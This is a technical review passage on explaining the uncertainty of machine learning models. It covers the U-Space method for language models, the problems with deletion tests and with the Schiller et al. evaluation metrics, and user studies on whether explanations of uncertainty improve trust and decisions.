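Braun and colleagues try to identify why a language model is uncertain from its hidden state. Their method, U-Space, distinguishes ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each type, they collect words that express the uncertainty and words that express the corresponding certainty. They estimate which direction in the hidden state makes the model more likely to produce each word, average the directions in each group, and subtract the certainty average from the uncertainty average. They then compare each token's hidden state with the four resulting directions to give the token a score for each type, without extra training or generating repeated answers.

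They also combine the four scores at the end of the model's reasoning into one number and multiply it by the average token entropy. Among answers of similar length, this number ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a correct one 68% to 71% of the time, compared with 64% to 69% for the best alternative on each model. Controlling for length matters because wrong answers tend to be longer. Length alone scored 69% without this control and 52% with it.

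This result supports the overall score but not the four labels. In one example, Qwen3.5 27B answers that Shakespeare never specifies whether Hamlet was left-handed. The method labels the word "specifies" as missing information, which fits the sentence. But the model may have little uncertainty about this answer, so the label could describe what the play leaves out rather than the model's uncertainty. The shares of the four types also always add up to one, even when there is hardly any uncertainty to divide.

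Braun and colleagues then added the directions to the hidden state, and the model became hesitant even about simple questions, so the directions do affect its behaviour. However, they come from words of doubt, so strengthening them would probably make the model write hesitantly whether or not it normally uses them to represent its own uncertainty. The researchers also tested pairs of prompts that created each type of doubt without naming it. The difference between the hidden states for ambiguous and clear prompts promoted the word "ambiguous", and the difference for conflicting evidence promoted "controversial". The models' hidden states evidently reflect these properties of a prompt, but the test doesn't show which property made a particular answer uncertain.

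## Testing whether an explanation of uncertainty is right

Researchers can check a prediction once they know the outcome, but no outcome shows how uncertain the model should have been. If a patient with a predicted risk of death of 0.24 dies, the death doesn't show whether the interval from 0.08 to 0.58 around that risk was too wide. Researchers can compare predicted risks with death rates over many patients, but they have no comparable data on the epistemic uncertainty about one patient. They therefore have nothing to check an explanation of that uncertainty against.

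The model's own estimate of its uncertainty may also be wrong. Suppose a network's uncertainty estimate for the 95-year-old patient is too low. An explanation that gives age a score near zero is faithful to what the network computes, but it would mislead the doctor. Highlighting age instead would be more useful but would misdescribe the network. Researchers therefore have to decide which of these errors a test should catch.

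The covariance method builds its uncertainty attributions from ordinary explanations, and these are also least reliable when epistemic uncertainty is high. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) added random noise to inputs and compared the Shapley rankings of the features before and after. They counted an explanation as stable if the two rankings agreed closely. Leaving out the more uncertain half of the cases raised the share of stable explanations from about 65% to 74% for wine data, from 81% to nearly 100% for beans, and from 88% to 100% for rice.

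### The deletion test

Most researchers use a deletion test, in which they change the features that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the model's uncertainty falls. The blurring and feature-replacement experiments described earlier are examples.

Replacing a feature to test an explanation can make the input unfamiliar. Suppose a network's epistemic uncertainty about a patient is 0.20 nats, of which 0.15 comes from an unusual blood test. A researcher replaces the result with an average one, which removes the 0.15. But average results never occurred in training alongside symptoms as severe as this patient's, and the strange combination adds 0.25. The uncertainty rises to 0.30, so a correct explanation fails the test. A wrong explanation can also pass, because a network can be confident about an image damaged by removing pixels, even if those pixels weren't the source of its uncertainty.

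*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states this problem as a formal condition. A test that hides or changes features is valid only if the model was trained on inputs changed in the same way. Few models in this literature were. Schiller and colleagues reduce the problem for tabular data by drawing each replacement value from training cases that resemble the rest of the input. For images they use blurring, but a blurred digit is still unusual for a network trained on sharp ones.

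The choice of test cases also matters. Bley and colleagues used the 100 most uncertain cases, whose uncertainty could fall a long way, while Schiller and colleagues chose cases at random. A random sample can include cases the model is already unusually certain about, and more typical values will tend to make it less certain about those, however good the explanation is.

Retraining the model without the removed features avoids testing it on unfamiliar inputs. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* removed the features with the highest uncertainty attributions from colorectal cancer data, retrained the model, and counted higher predictive performance as a sign of a better explanation. However, an explanation could score well by attributing uncertainty to features that are useless for prediction, since removing them does not reduce performance. The retrained model is also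 a different model, so its behaviour is weak evidence of why the original was uncertain.

Mikriukov and colleagues ran a deletion test on explanations of predictions, replacing up to five top-ranked features with typical values. Predictions with low epistemic uncertainty shifted more than those with high uncertainty, and the researchers conclude that explanations of the low-uncertainty predictions were more faithful. But they measured the shift in log odds, where confident predictions start further from even odds and so have further to move. Replacing randomly chosen features in the same cases would have shown how much of the difference came from these starting points.

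### Five properties and eight metrics

Schiller and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to replace this single test with several. They took four properties from Co-12, other researchers' list of twelve desirable properties for explanations of predictions, and added a fifth, conveyance, for explanations of uncertainty.

| Property | Metric | What it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Feature flipping | How uncertainty changes in the deletion test | Lower |
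| Consistency | Repeatability (cosine similarity and rank correlation) | Agreement between explanations of one input under different random seeds | Higher |
| Continuity | Relative input stability | The largest change in the explanation relative to a small change in the input | Lower |
| Compactness | Complexity | The entropy of the attributions, scaled to sum to one | Lower |
| Conveyance | Relative rank improvement | Whether a feature moves up the ranking when its value becomes extreme | Higher |
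| Conveyance | Uncertainty conveyance similarity (cosine similarity and rank correlation) | Agreement with a formula for how the network's randomness spreads to the attributions | Higher |

Repeatability and conveyance similarity each come in two versions, which makes eight metrics. Cosine similarity compares the relative sizes of two sets of attributions, while rank correlation compares only the order of the features.

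Schiller and colleagues tested the diagonal version of the covariance method on the Wine Quality dataset, which has 11 numeric features, and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. They trained each network on five splits of the data and explained 100 random test cases from each split. They created the random versions of the network with either Monte Carlo dropout or dropconnect, which switches off individual weights instead of whole units.

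The table gives the Wine Quality results, with the dropout score first and the dropconnect score second. Gradient × Input usually scored about the same as Integrated Gradients.

| Metric | Integrated Gradients | Relevance propagation | Sampled Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping | 1.119 / 0.891 | 1.115 / 0.898 | 1.219 / 0.941 | 1.209 / 0.947 |
| Repeatability (cosine) | 0.979 / 0.988 | 0.976 / 0.976 | 0.964 / 0.961 | 0.947 / 0.948 |
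| Repeatability (rank) | 0.967 / 0.975 | 0.961 / 0.965 | 0.005 / 0.014 | 0.128 / 0.115 |
| Relative input stability | 25.9 / 35.3 | 24.1 / 45.9 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 510.4 / 172.8 |
| Complexity | 1.704 / 1.624 | 1.722 / 1.689 | 2.378 / 2.375 | 2.356 / 2.357 |
| Relative rank improvement | 0.719 / 0.695 | 0.715 / 0.715 | −0.498 / −0.501 | −2.012 / −2.011 |
| Conveyance similarity (cosine) | 0.916 / 0.994 | 0.873 / 0.987 | 0.626 / 0.622 | 0.682 / 0.729 |
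| Conveyance similarity (rank) | 0.899 / 0.983 | 0.875 / 0.976 | 0.041 / 0.003 | 0.156 / 0.119 |

The sampled Shapley values have a cosine repeatability of 0.96 but a rank repeatability near zero. Their complexity is 2.38, close to the maximum of ln 11, or 2.40, which occurs when all 11 features get equal attributions. Because the attributions are almost equal, repeated runs give nearly the same numbers in a random order. The attributions are probably so similar because the covariance method counts all variation between explanations as uncertainty, including the noise from random sampling. That noise is similar for every feature, and here it seems to be much larger than the differences between the networks. More sampling would reduce the noise, so these scores don't show that Shapley values are unsuitable in principle.

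Nearly equal attributions also change little when the input changes, which may be why the sampled Shapley values scored best on relative input stability. Schiller and colleagues acknowledge that this metric missed a known flaw. A few extreme cases dominate its average because it divides by attributions that can be close to zero.

With dropout, every feature-flipping score on Wine Quality was above 1.1. Schiller and colleagues seem to have measured uncertainty relative to its starting value. If so, replacing the features that supposedly caused the uncertainty increased it on average. They recognise that replacing features can create new uncertainty and call for better measures of correctness.

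Dropconnect had lower feature-flipping scores than dropout on both datasets, falling from about 0.75 to 0.50 on MNIST. This doesn't show that dropconnect is better, because Schiller and colleagues applied it only to the last layer of each network to save computation, whereas dropout affected all the linear layers. The two also had different drop rates, 0.3 and 0.1 on Wine Quality.

The MNIST experiment left out LIME and replaced sampled Shapley values with a gradient-based approximation. Rank repeatability was 1.000 for every combination, so it couldn't distinguish between the methods. One likely reason is that most pixels in a digit image are black background and get almost no attribution in any run.

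Schiller and colleagues also examined the metrics themselves, in part by checking whether each one ranks the explanation methods in the same order from case to case, on a scale from −1 to 1. Feature flipping scored 0.85 on Wine Quality and 0.26 on MNIST, while relative rank improvement scored 0.62 and 0.03. Complexity, rank repeatability and conveyance similarity were steadier, and the researchers recommend these three for comparing methods.

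But a metric can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. An explanation that always attributes the uncertainty to the first feature, whatever the input and the network, would get perfect scores for complexity, repeatability and stability. Of the properties in this framework, only correctness and conveyance bear on whether an explanation is right.

### Conveyance

Conveyance is the degree to which uncertainty from a known source reaches the right features in the explanation. To compute relative rank improvement, a researcher moves one feature to four standard deviations above its mean and compares its rank before and after:

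improvement = (old rank − new rank) / old rank

A feature that rises from 10th to 1st place scores 0.9, but one that falls from 1st to 10th scores −9. Because of this asymmetry, randomly reshuffling 11 features would give an average score of −0.65 rather than zero. The average would be 0.73 if the changed feature always came first and −2.02 if it always came last.

Integrated Gradients scored 0.72, so it ranked the changed feature first nearly every time. Sampled Shapley values did slightly better than chance despite their negative score. LIME scored −2.01 and almost always ranked the changed feature last, which suggests a systematic effect.

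On MNIST, the researchers inverted the colours of 25 random patches in each image, and every method scored between −0.14 and −0.44. They interpret the negative scores as the changed pixels losing rank. But if the metric ranks all 784 pixels individually, random reshuffling would give about −2.6, so these scores are well above chance. A pixel that falls from 2nd to 10th place scores −4, which outweighs four pixels that each rise from 400th to 10th.

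A high score is also weak evidence of a good explanation. Four standard deviations is so extreme that someone could ignore the network, rank the features by their distance from the average, and still score close to the maximum.

The other metric, conveyance similarity, uses no altered inputs. It compares the observed variance of each attribution with an approximate formula. For dropout, the formula is

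variance of attribution i ≈ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ² p(1 − p) aⱼ²

where aⱼ is the activation of hidden unit j, p is the probability that dropout switches it off, and Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which attribution i changes with that activation. Suppose p is 0.1, two units have activations of 2 and 1, and the rates for one feature are 1 and 3. The predicted variance is 0.09 × (1 × 4 + 9 × 1), or 1.17. The metric is the similarity between the predicted and observed variances over all features.

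This baseline favours explanation methods that respond almost linearly to changes inside the network. The rates J come from the method that the metric is meant to evaluate, so the formula contains no independent information about which features cause the uncertainty. A method that assigned hidden units to input features at random could score almost perfectly, as long as its attributions were linear in the activations.

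Integrated Gradients with dropconnect had near-perfect scores on Wine Quality because dropconnect changed only the weights of the last layer, and both the network's output and its Integrated Gradients are linear in those weights. The formula is therefore exact, so only sampling noise separates the predicted variances from the observed ones. With dropout in several layers, the formula is only approximate and the scores are lower. On MNIST, the cosine version of the score for Gradient × Input was 0.08 with dropout and 0.99 with dropconnect.

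Within each explanation method, the two conveyance metrics hardly correlated from case to case, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.09 on Wine Quality. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the metrics capture different aspects of conveyance, since one tests a prior belief about which feature should matter and the other tests the mechanics of dropout. That is plausible, but the gradient-based methods also scored close to the maximum on rank improvement in nearly every case, which leaves little variation to correlate. Comparisons between methods on Wine Quality are broadly similar under both metrics, with Integrated Gradients scoring far above LIME and sampled Shapley values.

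### Known noise and planted shifts

Synthetic data can supply the missing label. The label was the set of features that determined the noise in the tests by Iversen and colleagues and by Watson and colleagues, and the true uncertainty in CLUE's test.

Tests on simulated data with a known source of noise check the model and the explanation together. Suppose blood pressure determines the noise in simulated patient data, but the network has wrongly learned that age does. An explanation that correctly reports the network's reliance on age would fail the test, while one that wrongly names blood pressure would pass. To separate the network's errors from the explanation's, a researcher can first compare the network's predicted variance with the true variance, then judge explanations only where the two agree.

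Planted shifts are better suited to epistemic uncertainty. Schiller and colleagues describe a test by Brown and Talbert, who trained a model on two features with strict upper and lower limits. They moved test cases outside those limits and counted how often the feature outside its limits had the highest uncertainty attribution. The test assumes that an unfamiliar value should raise uncertainty, but it doesn't require an estimate of the true uncertainty.

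However, the model may not react to the shift. If a network stays confident when a feature goes out of range, a faithful explanation shouldn't highlight that feature, but it then fails the test. Known noise is therefore the stronger test for aleatoric uncertainty, because researchers can check the model's estimate against the true variance. For epistemic uncertainty, they can do a similar check with models simple enough to have an exact posterior, such as Bayesian linear regression. Even then, the correct attributions depend on the choice of value function.

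Brown and Talbert also compared uncertainty attributions with ordinary ones, assuming that an uncertain feature should count against the prediction. Schiller and colleagues give the counterexample of an exceptionally large house, whose size is the main reason both to predict a high price and to doubt that prediction.

### Whether explanations help people

Measures of faithfulness and stability don't establish that an explanation is useful. *Uncertainty in XAI* (2024), a review of how people perceive uncertainty in explanations, suggests such metrics may be popular mainly because they are easy to measure. Studies with people are slower and more expensive, and most measure understanding, satisfaction or trust instead of decisions.

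*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest direct test of whether people understand a model's confidence when it is explained to them. The 180 online participants were given one of two tasks, in which a simple model predicted either people's incomes or whether employees would leave their jobs. Each task had 90 participants, split equally into groups that saw no explanation, counterfactual examples or charts. A counterfactual example might show that the model's confidence would fall from 57.8% to 30.1% if the person were a manager instead of a service worker. Participants then picked which of three people the model would be most confident about, gaining one point for a right answer and losing two for a wrong one.

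Both kinds of explanation improved scores and self-reported trust on both tasks, with fairly large effects. Charts produced more trust and satisfaction than examples on the income task, but not on the employment task. Understanding did not differ significantly between charts and examples on either task.

The control group saw no confidence scores, so the study can't separate the benefit of an explanation from the benefit of seeing the scores. Participants could also answer some questions almost by looking them up in the explanation. For example, the explanation might list the model's confidence for a manager, a skilled worker and a service worker, and participants would be asked about three people with those jobs. For features with categories, participants reached about 90% or more of their correct answers by matching examples in this way.

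Participants also misread some explanations. In the employment task, the researchers had represented categories such as job level as numbers. Among people who saw examples, 39 of the 41 errors the researchers classified on questions about these categories came from assuming that the model's confidence rose or fell steadily with the number. Le and colleagues recommend using words for categories. They left testing whether the explanations improve decisions to future work.

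In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), Newen, Bodemer and colleagues asked 196 people to imagine choosing an image-recognition system for a company. All of them saw accuracy figures, and 100 also saw a map of the images each model was certain or uncertain about, with a few examples. People who saw the maps trusted the better of two models more, by about half a standard deviation, although both had the same stated accuracy.

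The better model also had far fewer uncertain images, and 36 people said they had relied on the number of certain or uncertain points. Only 29 said they had checked whether the labels made sense for individual images. An overconfident model's map would also show few uncertain points, so the result doesn't show that people could tell whether a model's confidence was justified.

The maps did not make people more satisfied than the accuracy figures alone (p = 0.248) or increase their trust in the explanation (p = 0.933). Newen and colleagues report that people mistrusted the maps significantly more, but the p-value was 0.070, above their threshold of 0.05. Some participants found the maps' background shading confusing.

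Greater trust in a model helps only when it is warranted. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and doctors accept 75 of its right answers and 10 of its wrong ones. If an explanation leads them to accept five more answers, a trust questionnaire will show the same improvement whether those five are right or wrong. The study of five medical experts described earlier included wrong predictions, but it had no control group and didn't ask whether the experts would change their diagnosis.

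Most evidence about decisions comes from studies that show people confidence scores or explain predictions. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), an earlier study found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust to a model's performance, but that this was not enough to improve joint decisions. Explaining individual predictions had no noticeable effect on how people adjusted their trust. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on two datasets and found no evidence that they substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

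*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reported a more positive result from a question-answering task in which people worked with an AI system. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, while the system's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched. This suggests that people act more readily on reasons they can check than on a number, though the explanations were about the answers and not the uncertainty.

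Medical reviews also find mixed effects. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that explanations increased clinicians' trust in 24 of 33 assessments and improved diagnostic performance in 23 of 34, with no significant change in four. One improvement was a rise in accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

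To find out whether explaining uncertainty improves decisions, researchers need to compare it with explaining the prediction and with giving no explanation, both when the system is right and when it is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes such an experiment on fact-checking. Every participant sees a claim with the system's verdict and its certainty, and can open the evidence. One group also gets an explanation of the uncertainty, a second gets an explanation of the verdict, and a third gets no explanation. Each person judges correct and incorrect verdicts at high and low certainty, and can choose to do more research instead of deciding. Participants also rate how useful the explanation was, so the researchers can check whether the explanations people rate highly are the ones that help them reject wrong verdicts.
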